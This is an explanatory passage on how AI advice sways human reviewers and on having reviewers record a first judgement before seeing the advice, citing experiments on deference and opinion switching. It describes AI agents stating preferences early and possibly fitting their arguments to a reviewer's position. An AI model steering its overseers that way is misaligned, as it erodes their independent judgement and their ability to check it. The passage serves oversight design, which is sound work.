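According to KIberblick, in 77% of decisions in the analysts' experiment, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and many analysts probably had no opinion yet. To make a reviewer's judgement more independent, agents could ask for the person's view first or make the best case for each option, as Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest.

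If reviewers write down their judgement before they see any advice, the advice can't have shaped it, and anyone can later compare it with their final judgement. The AI shouldn't see that first judgement before it gives its advice, because it could otherwise fit its arguments to the reviewer's position.

*Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) shows what such a record can reveal. Participants answered questions, read an AI's analysis and could then revise their answers. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. Their confidence rose in 35.9% of cases and fell in 5.1%, and some said they had deferred to the AI as an expert source. The researchers could not have measured these changes from the final answers alone.

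The rise in accuracy is also a reason not to withhold the advice. An overseer can keep both judgements, using the final one to make the decision and comparing it with the first to measure the AI's influence. How the AI presents its advice matters too. Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) tested 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States on four biases, such as reluctance to abandon a project after spending money on it. AI advice could reduce these biases, but the effect depended on the bias and on the AI's design. One version, for example, encouraged people to reflect.

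Writing down a view first may not stop people from changing it. Analysts who had already taken a side still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. A written record might make them less likely to switch, but the experiment didn't test that. It would at least keep them from forgetting that they had changed their minds.

Forming a first judgement takes time, especially when reviewers must do the analysis without help, so a random device can also select which decisions require one. Suppose reviewers would agree with the AI half the time on their own and 86% of the time after hearing its advice. In a sample of 100 decisions, they would agree with it in about 50 before the advice and 86 after, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Reviewers would have changed their judgement in at least 36 of those decisions, and a second expert who had not seen the advice could check whether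 the changes were improvements.
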